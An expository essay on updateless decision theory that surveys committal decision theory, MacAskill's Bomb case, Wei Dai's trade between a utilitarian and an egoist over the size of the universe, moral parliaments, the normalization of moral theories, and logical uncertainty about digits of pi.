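A theory can also recommend its own replacement for reasons that don't count against it. Meacham discusses when a decision rule recommends itself, a question the philosopher Brian Skyrms raised in 1982, and describes some cases where it doesn't. Someone who has seen a coin land heads, but will forget this before betting, would do better with a rule that always bets on heads. Someone who now cares about other people's happiness, but expects to care only about money later, would prefer a rule that keeps promoting happiness. Because these cases result from bad memory or changing values, Meacham considers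 only agents that keep their values, update properly on their evidence and expect to follow their rule.

Even among these agents, EDT sometimes fails to recommend itself. Meacham discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If told it will win, an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox because it prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If told it will lose, it also bets on the Red Sox, because it prefers losing $1 to losing $2. On average, it wins once, loses nine times and ends up $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and ends up $7 ahead on average. If the EDT agent could bind itself before hearing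 from the predictor, it would commit to betting on the Yankees too.

Defenders of CDT have a more general objection. With the right rewards, it can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything. If a powerful being will give you millions for believing that Paris is in Ohio, you may do well to acquire the belief, but it will still be false. Similarly, a CDT agent's willingness to pay to become a one-boxer doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

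The usual reply is to count only fair rewards. By Demski's standard, a prize for holding a belief is unfair if the belief makes no difference to how the agent behaves. Newcomb's problem is fair because the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes, not on how it decides. Two-boxers can accept this difference and still say that the predictor rewards an irrational act. The reply answers the objection that an agent might become anything, but it doesn't show that whatever is rewarded in fair problems is also rational.

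### Facts the agent already knew

In 2010, some discussion on LessWrong centred on the stronger claim that self-modification is the *only* good justification for updateless choice. On this view, you should pay Omega because you would have wanted to turn yourself into someone who pays. If you never had a motive to do that, you shouldn't pay.

The difference shows up in a more drastic version of Omega's game. Omega tosses a biased coin with a one-in-a-thousand chance of heads. If it lands heads, the agent chooses whether Omega will save humanity or destroy it. If it lands tails, Omega saves humanity only if it has predicted that the agent would choose destruction on heads. The probabilities that humanity survives are:

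- If the agent would choose destruction on heads: 999/1000
- If the agent would choose rescue on heads: 1/1000

An agent that expects to play this game tomorrow should rewrite itself to choose destruction on heads, even though that choice will look horrible if heads comes up. But suppose Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star Alpha Centauri purple on tails. The agent has always known that the star isn't purple. Once it understands the game, it can work out that the coin landed heads, so it has no motive to install a rule that chooses destruction. If self-modification is the only justification for updateless choice, the agent should save humanity in this second case.

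The argument therefore doesn't cover facts that an agent knew before it first had a chance to rewrite itself. An agent that becomes updateless for this reason will set time 0 at the moment of the change. A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* raises the same issue about selfish values. The commenter is unsure whether we should freeze them as they are, rewind them to an earlier state, or even keep our "irrational" decision theory, perhaps because we value having one that isn't too alien.

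In the star example, the agent could have had a motive to rewrite itself even though it had known the star's colour all its life, because it might not have known what the colour meant. Before Omega explained the game, the agent might have thought it just as likely that *heads* would turn the star purple. An ordinary star would then have meant tails, the outcome in which a disposition to choose destruction saves everyone.

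A further argument for choosing destruction applies whatever motives the agent has had. Had the coin landed tails, there might have been nobody living under an ordinary star, but Omega could still have worked out what such a person would choose. That merely possible person would wrongly reason, "I exist and the star isn't purple, so the coin landed heads", and Omega would destroy humanity because of the mistake. Real people can't use this reasoning without their merely possible counterparts using it too, since both reason in exactly the same way.

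This argument supports a time 0 earlier than anything the agent has observed. But accepting it requires giving weight to an outcome that the agent is certain didn't happen, which an updating agent has no reason to do. An agent that accepts the argument has changed its mind about which possibilities should count, rather than merely found that a rewrite would be beneficial.

### Is it a fault to be unable to bind yourself?

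In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend standard decision theory against cases in which it seems to lead agents into disaster. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. She can safely take any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

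When Satan offers her a piece, Eve reasons that taking it can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many pieces, since that depends on all the others. She also gains a little by taking it, whatever she does about the rest. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she eats the whole apple, loses Eden and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she might stop after a hundred pieces, keep Eden and still eat nearly all the apple.

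Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's theory isn't to blame. They argue that the ability to bind yourself is useful, but that lacking it isn't a failure of rationality, and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". A defender of CDT can say the same about an agent that loses money because it couldn't rewrite itself in time. If the agent later gains access to its own code, it should rewrite itself, but the need to do so isn't evidence that its theory was wrong.

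Meacham rejects this defence and compares it to an excuse made for CDT in the Death in Damascus case. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city a very reliable predictor said the man would choose. If the man follows CDT and expects to go to Damascus, he will judge Aleppo safer, and vice versa, so he can't settle on either. The excuse is that he would have an even chance of surviving if he could choose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict. But a man with such a coin is in a different situation, and his success doesn't help the man without one. Similarly, nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the grounds that an omniscient agent wouldn't have needed it.

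The excuse would be better if *no* theory could help an agent that can't bind itself. Meacham shows that one can, by building the wish to bind into the theory. "Committal decision theory" tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start. Let a strategy be a full plan for every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy *S* is

Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*),

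where the sum runs over all the ways *w* the world might be. The first term is the initial probability of *w* if the agent follows *S*, which one can work out either causally or evidentially, and the second is the value the agent initially gave to *w*. The agent finds the best strategy, or a good enough one if there is no best, and does whatever it prescribes for the present situation. Eve can stop after a hundred pieces without any special power to tie her hands.

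Committal decision theory is very close to UDT, and it doesn't require the agent to have made any plan or promise. The theory still takes evidence into account, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for agents with different evidence. But its recommendations depend on what "initial" means. Meacham suggests that the initial probabilities might be the ones the agent actually started with, the ones it ought to have had before it had any evidence, or those of an ideal agent in its place. Another version uses the agent's current values and averages over what it now thinks its initial probabilities might have been.

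Many people ask why it would be reasonable to act on old beliefs instead of current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends, anyone who asks this is already assuming that committal decision theory is wrong. If it means whatever committal decision theory recommends, the agent is doing what is reasonable given its current beliefs, since these determine which act its strategy prescribes. This shows that committal decision theory is coherent, but a defender of standard decision theory could reply in the same way to a committal theorist.

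Committal decision theory can also give bad advice to people who might not follow it. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The theory tells her to go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. An agent that could rewrite itself might remove the temptation first, but she can't.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill's case Bomb makes the downside of updateless choice much more vivid. In one version, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that leaves you with hours of cleaning. Taking Left does you no harm if it is empty, but if it contains a live bomb, you will burn to death. Omega, now long dead, put a bomb in Left only if it predicted that you would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left. Its chance of error was one in a trillion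 trillion. You see a bomb in Left.

CDT and EDT both tell you to take Right, but UDT, with time 0 set before the prediction, almost certainly tells you to take Left. An agent with a policy of taking Right will almost certainly have to clean up the glitter, while one with a policy of taking Left will almost certainly find Left empty and walk away. Even if burning to death were as bad as a trillion years of cleaning, a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of it would be only as bad as about 32 microseconds of cleaning.

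Before the prediction, CDT, EDT and UDT agents would all be willing to install the rule "take Left". They disagree only about what to do once they see the bomb. At that point, the agent knows that either Omega made one of its extremely rare mistakes or the agent isn't going to take Left after all. Critics think it absurd to burn to death for a policy that can no longer benefit anyone. Defenders reply that agents who follow the policy almost never see a bomb. Both are right about the facts, and testing whether an agent would rewrite itself before the prediction can't settle which act is rational afterwards.

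A 2026 proposal is meant to avoid the dispute by treating updatelessness as a theory of commitment. We would still use decision theory to determine which choices are rational, but we would use "commitment theory" to determine which choices to bind ourselves to make, even if they will be irrational when the time comes. The central idea is a single "great commitment", made as soon as possible, to do from then on whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing.

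Suppose you are dying in the desert without any money, and a driver who can predict your behavior almost perfectly will take you to the city only if they expect you to pay $1,000 when you get there. Once you arrive, you gain nothing by paying. According to Meacham's theory, paying is rational. On the commitment reading, you can agree with a causal theorist that paying is irrational and do it anyway, because the great commitment got you out of the desert. Someone who takes Left in Bomb can likewise admit that Right is the rational choice.

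This makes updateless behaviour easier for a causal theorist to accept, at least where the predictions are still to come. But the great commitment is less of a tautology than it sounds, because "would have been good" has to mean good from some point of view. An agent that judges by its present beliefs has no motive to extend the commitment to a coin it already knows landed tails. Supporters of commitment theory want to include such cases, so they still need a reason to consult an earlier point of view. An agent also needs a way to work out what a commitment would achieve, and CDT and EDT still disagree about that, for example when the agent is dealing with someone who reasons much as it does.

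Humans would also have to be able to make the great commitment without rewriting their brains. Ordinary resolutions give some reason for hope, since people who decide in the evening to get up early often do so, even though they would rather stay in bed. A resolution to take Left would be much harder to keep with a live bomb in view.

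## Learning how much value the universe can hold

In 2014, Wei Dai gave an example in which the size of the universe takes the place of Omega's coin. Two people would have gained from a deal about that size before they learned it, but they never made one.

### Tom and Eve

Tom is a total utilitarian. He wants to maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and he cares about people in the distant future almost as much as about people alive today. Eve is an egoist who cares only about her own wellbeing, and more about her wellbeing in the near future than in later years.

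Both give even odds to two hypotheses. On one, the universe can support only about 10^120 operations (elementary steps of computation) before life and deliberate thought become impossible. On the other, it can support at least 3^^^3 operations, which equals a tower of powers more than 7.6 trillion threes high. Dai made up the odds and the larger number for illustration.

The deal is that Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and Eve gives Tom $100,000 if it is large. If a dollar is worth the same to Eve in either universe, her expected gain is

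0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000.

Tom expects to lose the same number of dollars. But he would spend his money on improving the chances that civilisation turns out well, and far more depends on that in the large universe. Suppose a dollar is worth *k* times as much to him there. Measured in small-universe dollars, his expected gain is

0.5 × $100,000 × *k* − 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 × (*k* − 10).

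He should therefore accept if *k* is more than 10. If a dollar raises civilisation's chance of flourishing by the same tiny amount in both universes, *k* is the value of a flourishing large universe divided by the value of a flourishing small one. For a utilitarian who simply adds up wellbeing, *k* is far too large to write out.

A utilitarian whose values have an upper bound might refuse the deal. Suppose each additional happy life matters less as the total grows, and a flourishing small universe already holds half of the greatest possible value. Then *k* can't be more than 2. Tom can accept only if the small universe holds less than a tenth of the greatest value he recognises.

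### After the discovery

Suppose physicists now establish that the universe is small. Nobody signed anything. Should Tom hand over his $1 million?

| When Tom becomes updateless | His time 0 | What he does after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Never, because he updates throughout | None | Keeps his money |
| Before the discovery | Before the discovery | Pays Eve |
| After the discovery | The date of the change | Keeps his money |
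| After the discovery | His earlier ignorance | Pays Eve |

If Tom rewrites himself on CDT's advice after the discovery, he will keep his money. He will pay only if he is also persuaded to judge his policy as if he had not yet made the discovery.

Even an updateless Tom pays only if his policy would have earned him something in the large universe. Omega rewards the right policy by stipulation, but Eve would have to give up $100,000 after learning that the universe was large, when she had nothing left to gain. She would need to be updateless herself, or bound to the deal in some other way, and reasonably good at judging whether Tom would have paid. Let *c* be the amount by which Tom's willingness to pay raises the probability that she pays. The deal is worth following only if *c* × *k* is more than 10. If *c* is just 1 percent, *k* has to be more than 1,000, which is still no obstacle if Tom's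 values have no upper bound.

Discoveries in cosmology also leave some doubt about whether value is finite. In *What is the upper limit of value?* (2021), Manheim and Sandberg argue that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits economic growth, and the physics of information sets a much higher but still finite limit on value in a broader sense. In *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum discussion of the paper, one participant gives a probability of more than 0.1 percent that we are wrong about value being finite, and concludes that the expected value is still infinite.

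Doubts like this matter a lot if Tom updates. If a dollar is worth a trillion times as much to him in the large universe, a 0.1 percent chance of living there accounts for nearly all the value he sees in a dollar, so the discovery will hardly change how he spends his money.

An updateless Tom needs to know how often the evidence would have misled him. Suppose he cares almost exclusively about the large universe and is sure that Eve would keep the bargain. In that universe, he receives $100,000 if the evidence is right and loses $1 million if it wrongly points to a small universe. The deal is good for him if the evidence would be right in that universe more than 10 times out of 11, or about 91 percent of the time. So he can pay Eve even if he thinks the physicists may be mistaken. But if he thinks the large universe might contain infinite value, both policies may have infinite expected value,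 and he can no longer choose between them by comparing expected values.

### A parliament of moral theories

Tom and Eve are each certain of their values, but many people think both have a point. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) describes a model he was developing with Toby Ord for people who don't know which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

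In Bostrom's example, someone assigns a 10 percent probability to total utilitarianism and 90 percent to egoism. The parliament mostly chooses selfish acts, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on other issues to get their way on the ones they consider most important. The person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live selfishly.

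Under ordinary majority voting, the 90 egoists could ignore the 10 utilitarians. Bostrom therefore imagines that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This belief makes even a small bloc worth bargaining with.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, work through an example in which Kira is choosing her dinner:

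| Moral view | Kira's credence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most probable, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. The parliament doesn't require converting units of wrongness on one theory into units on another. A theory that implies everything is a catastrophe also gets no extra seats, because seats depend only on a theory's probability.

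Dai noticed that delegates in such a parliament could make the same deal as Tom and Eve. Suppose 50 of your 100 delegates agree with Tom and 50 with Eve, and nobody yet knows the size of the universe. Tom's delegates offer all their votes in the small universe for five extra votes in the large one. Eve's delegates expect to gain

0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 votes,

and Tom's delegates accept if a vote is worth more than ten times as much to them in the large universe. If the universe then turns out to be small, Eve's delegates have all 100 votes.

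Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* describes suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms", whose energy an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. Many total utilitarians think that preventing this astronomical waste should take priority over almost everything else. Dai concluded that if his parliament had been active when an unlimited universe seemed a good possibility, the delegates who cared about astronomical waste would have traded away their votes in a universe like ours, and delegates who care little about it would now be in control.

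The conclusion is surprising because 10^120 operations would be enough for an astronomical number of lives. Utilitarian concerns lose their influence even in a universe this large, because it might have been larger.

How many of the utilitarian delegates would sell their votes depends on how much more they value a larger universe. In a later discussion, Dai thought that more than 80 percent of the delegates who care about astronomical waste would consider a universe with 10^(10^120) operations at least 100 times as valuable as one with 10^120. Another participant estimated 50 or 60 percent. Under either estimate, some of these delegates might keep their votes, so utilitarianism could lose only part of its influence in the trade.

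### Should the trade bind anyone?

The delegates never made this deal, but that doesn't matter to an updateless agent. According to the wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, such an agent is supposed to behave as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make. The deal is also more plausible within one person than between Tom and Eve, because the person who decides whether to honour it in the small universe would reason in much the same way in the large one. But somebody who rejects updateless choice can reply that a deal nobody made creates no obligations.

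One critic of Dai's argument thought that people can reach much the same conclusion without it. A philanthropist who is unsure how large the universe is might plan to spend equal amounts on short-term and long-term causes. If she learns that it is large, she should shift money to long-term causes because they now seem more valuable, and if she learns that it is small, she should do the opposite.

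This works if she already has a common scale for comparing the two kinds of cause, but the parliament doesn't have one. Its seats depend on credences in moral theories, which needn't change when she learns the size of the universe. Without the trade, the votes stay at 50 to 50 in both universes. Even with a common scale, ordinary updating may give a very different answer from the trade, since the value of 10^120 operations could still far outweigh every short-term cause.

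The same critic pointed out that a person may be unable to keep both sides of the bargain. Making huge personal sacrifices for the far future could leave someone too miserable to work well for years, so Eve's delegates might have nothing to offer in the large universe. That would be a good reason to reject a deal that required such sacrifices. But utilitarian delegates who care enormously about the large universe would trade their votes for much less, such as a few more hours of useful work each month, which most people could manage.

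The timing of the parliament's meetings is a more serious problem. If it handles one decision at a time, with a new distribution of seats each time, it misses trades across time that every theory would welcome. Newberry and Ord say that such a parliament can choose a series of acts that is worse than another available series. A single decision covering the person's whole life can include all these trades, but it is "intractably complex". Newberry and Ord recommend common sense about when to convene the parliament. Dai's argument requires something much closer to the lifelong version, because the delegates have to trade votes before they know which universe they are in.

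Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives an example of how choosing one step at a time can go wrong. You are evenly divided between two moral theories, and you know that a new argument will soon move you to 60–40 in favour of one of them. You will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory you have come to favour and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both.

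If you follow whichever theory you then favour, you will choose the bold option. But suppose the first theory is true. The argument will favour it with a probability of 60 percent, so the expected value of your plan on that theory is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The same is true of the second theory. A plan to choose the safe option is worth 4 on both theories, so the plan you are following is worse on both. A parliament can agree on the safe option if it meets before the argument appears. If it meets only afterwards, it will probably make the same mistake, because the 60 delegates on the winning side will have no reason to compromise.

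You could avoid the trap by making the better plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring moral evidence, and that it is hard to see why one point in time should be special. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the plan could have taken the new argument into account, and in this case it was better not to. The second objection applies to every choice of time 0, including the one that makes Tom pay.

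Critics also worry that the delegates could trade away too much power. One commenter argued that a parliament able to make deals could settle on a single goal and pursue it from then on, but that a good goal would have to depend on facts discovered later. Unconditional transfers of power are therefore worse than agreements in which each delegate's share depends on what is discovered.

Dai's trade already depends on one discovery, the size of the universe. The reply to the commenter was that both sides could still want to give up further sensitivity if the future turns out to be short. Eve's delegates always want Tom's delegates to have less power, and Tom's delegates are willing to give up power in the less important universe.

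Even so, the delegates should add some conditions. Suppose you learn that the universe is small, and later find a moral argument that raises your credence in total utilitarianism from 50 to 90 percent. The new argument can't influence you if Tom's delegates sold all the votes their theory would ever have in a small universe, but it can if they sold only the 50 votes they had at the time. They might also want their votes back if the physicists turn out to be wrong. Returning votes would be easier to arrange than returning Tom's $1 million, which Eve may already have spent.

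### Dai's doubts and larger universes

Dai did not fully accept the conclusion either. He said it had made him more sceptical of the parliamentary model, but that other ways of handling moral uncertainty face the same difficulty. If moral theories can't trade, you may choose an option even though every theory considers another at least as good. If they can trade, the utilitarian delegates may give up their votes before you learn anything about the universe. He even considered that there may be no correct way to handle moral uncertainty.

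Dai knew of no specific argument against applying UDT here, but he doubted the conclusion because it was counterintuitive and UDT might be wrong. He also doubted it because nobody knew what the theory implied for humans, or even exactly what its mathematics was, since logical uncertainty was still unsolved. In a reply under richard_ngo's *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019), Dai still described his question as a central open problem and found it strange that philosophers had written so little about it. Another participant suggested giving every delegate the same attitude to delay, or having separate delegates for patient and impatient egoists and altruists, but suspected that similar problems would appear in another form.

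In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai suggested that utilitarians who don't accept the trade could instead look for value outside our universe. Someone in a much larger universe might be simulating ours, and we might be able to escape into that universe or persuade the simulators to let us out. Beings elsewhere might also work out what we would decide and act on it without simulating us. Our choices could then affect places where far more than 10^120 operations are possible.

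If so, discovering a limit on our own universe wouldn't show how much value our decisions can affect. Tom would be making an expensive mistake if he had agreed to pay whenever his *universe* was small, because he cared whether the *attainable value* was small.

Dai thought people could very easily make a philosophical mistake about whether, how and why to escape from a simulation, with no experiments to reveal the error. He therefore wanted civilisation to become better at philosophy before trying to escape, and hoped advanced AI would help people correct their philosophical mistakes instead of simply deferring to them.

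### Putting moral theories on one scale

A limit on value can also matter to an agent that never considers trades. Under the main rival to the parliamentary model, the agent maximises expected choice-worthiness. It multiplies an option's value on each moral theory by its credence in that theory, then adds the results. This requires a common scale for measuring value across the theories.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the difficulty using a choice that would halve average wellbeing but quadruple the population. Making this choice is wrong under average utilitarianism, but refusing it is wrong under total utilitarianism because total wellbeing would double. Neither theory provides a way to determine which mistake is worse. If you treat the stakes as equal under both theories in a world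 with one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice that affects population size, whereas average utilitarianism will do so if you equalize the stakes in a world with 10^100 people.

One solution is to rescale each theory's values so that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same for every theory. If these are the best and worst *attainable* outcomes, learning the limits of the universe can change how much each theory counts.

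Suppose an agent is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and egoism. The utilitarian scale runs from 0 to 1,000 in a small universe and from 0 to 1,000,000 in a large one, while the egoist scale runs from 0 to 100 in both. The agent again gives even odds to the two universes, so the expected utilitarian range is 500,500.

The agent could fund a safety project, a clinic, or both. The safety project would raise the chance of the best future instead of the worst by one percentage point. The clinic would add 50 units of wellbeing in either universe. Funding each project would reduce egoist value by half a unit, which is 0.005 of the egoist range. Since the agent has equal credence in egoism and utilitarianism, it funds a project if the utilitarian gain is more than 0.005 of the utilitarian range.

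| Project and scale | Utilitarian gain if the universe is small | Utilitarian gain if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Safety project, scale reset after the discovery | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Safety project, scale fixed beforehand | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| Clinic, scale reset after the discovery | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Clinic, scale fixed beforehand | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Before the discovery, the agent would fund the safety project, whose expected gain is 0.01, but not the clinic. If it then learns that the universe is small and resets the scale, each unit of wellbeing counts about 500 times as much as before, and it funds both projects. If it learns this but keeps the old scale, it funds neither.

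The same discovery can therefore increase or decrease the influence of total utilitarianism. Keeping the old scale has a similar effect to Dai's trade, because the theory has little influence over the safety project in the small universe and more in the large one. With 3^^^3 in place of 1,000,000, it would have almost no influence in our universe. In his 2019 reply, Dai mentioned that his problem also has a version for expected choice-worthiness.

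Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend a fixed scale, set using all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by its "fundamental prior", the probabilities it starts with before learning anything. If the agent used its current probabilities instead, its comparison between theories would change as it learned about the world. They warn that it could then choose something knowing that it will later wish it had chosen differently. The agent in the example has this kind of problem. Before the discovery, it would want to stop its later self from funding the clinic, so it has a motive to rewrite itself.

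They also reject setting a new scale for each decision. Doing so can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also prevents any decision from having higher stakes under one theory than under another, although a Kantian may consider a lie much more serious than a utilitarian does. Their preferred method equalises the variance, rather than the range, of the values each theory assigns to the agent's possible options, but it too uses the fundamental prior. So on their view, learning a limit on value may change what the agent should do, but it shouldn't change the scale.

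Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the probabilities they assigned in the past. He also points out that total utilitarianism has no best possible outcome, because any sum of happiness could be larger, so it is impossible to equalise ranges over all conceivable options.

A physical limit on value could solve this last problem by giving the theory a finite range, but only if the agent sets its scale after discovering the limit and completely rules out an unlimited universe. If the agent fixes its scale beforehand, while giving some probability to a universe with no limit, the expected range is infinite, so no finite amount of wellbeing has any weight.

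## Learning mathematical facts the agent could have computed

Tom needed evidence to learn the size of his universe, but an agent can work out a remote digit of pi just by thinking. The digit could never have been different, so an agent that gives something up for the sake of a world where it is different is making a sacrifice for an impossible world. The digit may also be harder to ignore than a coin toss, which the agent can ignore by leaving one observation out of its calculations. Choosing a policy takes a lot of calculation, and the agent may compute the digit along the way even if nobody tells it the answer.

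Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe logical uncertainty well. It gives probability 1 to everything that follows from premises the agent is certain of, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic should already be certain of every digit of pi. But someone who hasn't calculated a remote digit will treat it as about equally likely to be odd or even.

### Paperclips and staples

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Wei Dai imagines an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Omega tells the agent that it has put it in charge of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. Had the digit been even, Omega would have made a different universe and put a staples maximizer in charge. The agent checks the digit and finds that it is odd.

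| Millionth digit | Who is in charge | Result if they keep control | Result if they hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staples maximizer | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

A staples maximizer now asks for control. It argues that both of them would have agreed to exchange universes before they knew the digit. The paperclip maximizer would then have expected:

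- With the exchange: ½ × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19 paperclips
- Without it: ½ × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9 paperclips

Once the paperclip maximizer knows that the digit is odd, the exchange costs it 10^10 paperclips and brings it none.

The advance calculation assumes that the staples maximizer would have kept its side of the deal, but the staples maximizer, like Eve, doesn't have to be very trustworthy. The exchange is worth making if the paperclip maximizer's willingness to hand over control raises the probability that the staples maximizer would do the same by more than one in ten billion.

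Dai then asked what the agent would do if it could rewrite itself. Suppose Omega explains the game a day early, without revealing the digit, when the agent lacks the computing power to work it out. Omega offers to replace the agent with a program that will hand over control if asked. The agent accepts, because 5 × 10^19 is more than 5 × 10^9. If Omega makes the offer after the agent has computed the digit, the agent refuses, even though its goal and the game are the same.

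The agent has to be extremely sure that the digit is odd before it refuses to hand over control. If *p* is its probability that the digit is odd, the program that hands over control is worth (1 − *p*) × 10^20 paperclips and the program that keeps it is worth *p* × 10^10. Suppose the agent computes the digit on a machine that makes a mistake once in a billion runs, and gets "odd". If Omega hasn't yet said who will be in charge, the agent should still hand over control, because a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^20 paperclips is worth 10^11, while keeping control is worth about 10^10.

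Dai was thinking of two people who are building an AI together and must settle its goals before they know how good it will be at achieving them. They could fix a weight for each person's goals now, or have the AI work out a bargain later. Suppose the AI will be able to produce either 100 units of what one of them wants or 1 unit of what the other wants, and neither knows whose goal will be the easier one. With equal weights, the AI will put all its resources into the easier goal, so each person expects ½ × 100 = 50 units. If it splits its resources equally instead, each expects ½ × 50 + ½ × 0.5 = 25.25 units. Both people do better in expectation with fixed weights, but one of them will get nothing and will wish they had waited for the AI to do its calculations.

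### A bet on the digit

A LessWrong user known as cousin_it defended the exchange using a version of Nesov's game in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had it been odd. The argument has four steps:

1. A good decision theory tells an agent to do whatever it would have committed itself to doing.
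2. Making a commitment is like writing a successor.
3. Suppose the writer can't compute the digit but the successor will be able to. The writer has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor should pay if asked.
4. Writing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd.

At even odds, the bet is worth $4,950, so an agent willing to bet on digits of pi should write "pay". By the first step, an agent that never wrote a successor should also pay, even when it can see the digit as clearly as 2 + 2 = 4.

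In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), cousin_it concludes that such an agent would need a fixed "logical prior", a set of initial probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after learning which ones are true. The agent would then have to accept bargains that benefit worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5. This seemed startling, and cousin_it asked whether it could be avoided.

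The last three steps are hard to fault, but they only show what somebody who doesn't know the digit should write. Applying the argument to an agent that already knows the digit requires the first step. In the comments, cousin_it said that a fixed logical prior is very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Dai was asking "what decision theory should I be following?", which seemed much harder.

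### Where you are and what exists

Nesov replied that learning a mathematical fact is different from seeing a coin land. On this view, the heads world and the tails world both exist and matter equally, and the coin shows the agent which one it is in. But a mathematical fact can show that one of the worlds doesn't exist, and so has no value. The paperclip maximizer should keep control, because there is no "even" world in which anybody could repay it.

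Nesov also questioned the third step of the bet argument. A policy can depend on facts that the agent will compute later, just as it can depend on later observations, so the writer could tell its successor to compute the digit first and then act on the answer. Another commenter pointed out that this makes no difference here, because Omega asks for money only when the digit is odd, and an instruction for being asked when it is even would never apply. Nesov agreed that there was only one decision to make, and thought it should be "don't cooperate".

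Neither side was confident for long. cousin_it wrote that one of Nesov's replies had refuted the bet argument, then took this back because of the point that there was only one thing to decide. Dai's offer of a rewrite troubled Nesov. A player who doesn't know the digit can hope for 10^20, while a player who knows it gets 10^10 or nothing, so the knowledge seemed to make things worse whatever the digit was. Nesov then decided that this wasn't mysterious, because only the loser can receive the large prize, only the winner can give it, and a winner who knows that it has won has no reason to do so. But Nesov withdrew this explanation too and admitted to not knowing how to make such decisions, and Dai was "in a similar state".

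Omega's request is difficult to handle because the agent learns from it something about the value of its whole policy. When an ordinary coin lands tails, "pay on tails" is still worth $4,950 by the time-0 beliefs, and an updateless agent still accepts those beliefs. When the agent learns that the digit is odd, it also learns that its time-0 beliefs assigned probability one half to something impossible. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes this as a new problem that violates UDT's assumptions, and tentatively favors refusing to pay.

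Nesov's distinction depends on a view about what exists. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* notes that ignoring a coin toss fits well with modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, but that it is unclear what metaphysics would make sense of ignoring a calculation. Someone who thinks the heads world is just as unreal as the even world will see little difference between the two cases, and could pay in both or refuse in both.

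There is also a defence of paying that doesn't involve impossible worlds. Suppose the agent plays 1,000 games, each with a different digit. About half the digits will be even, so an agent that always pays when asked will make roughly

500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4,950,000,

and all of it will be real money. An agent that always refuses will make nothing. When cousin_it suggested something like this, Nesov objected that the agent would then be cooperating with the players of other games, which changes the problem. They agreed that the agent should pay to the extent that nobody can isolate its decision from all those others, and that the problem should then mention them. What remains in dispute is a single game, with a single digit, played by an agent that cares about nothing else.

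### What would have happened if pi were different?

If the digit is even, Omega has to work out whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been odd. But an agent that checked the digit would have found that it was even. A commenter argued that the game therefore isn't well defined, and cousin_it conceded that stating the problem was starting to look about as hard as solving it. The same problem arises in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with statements about what an agent would do "if a digit of pi was different".

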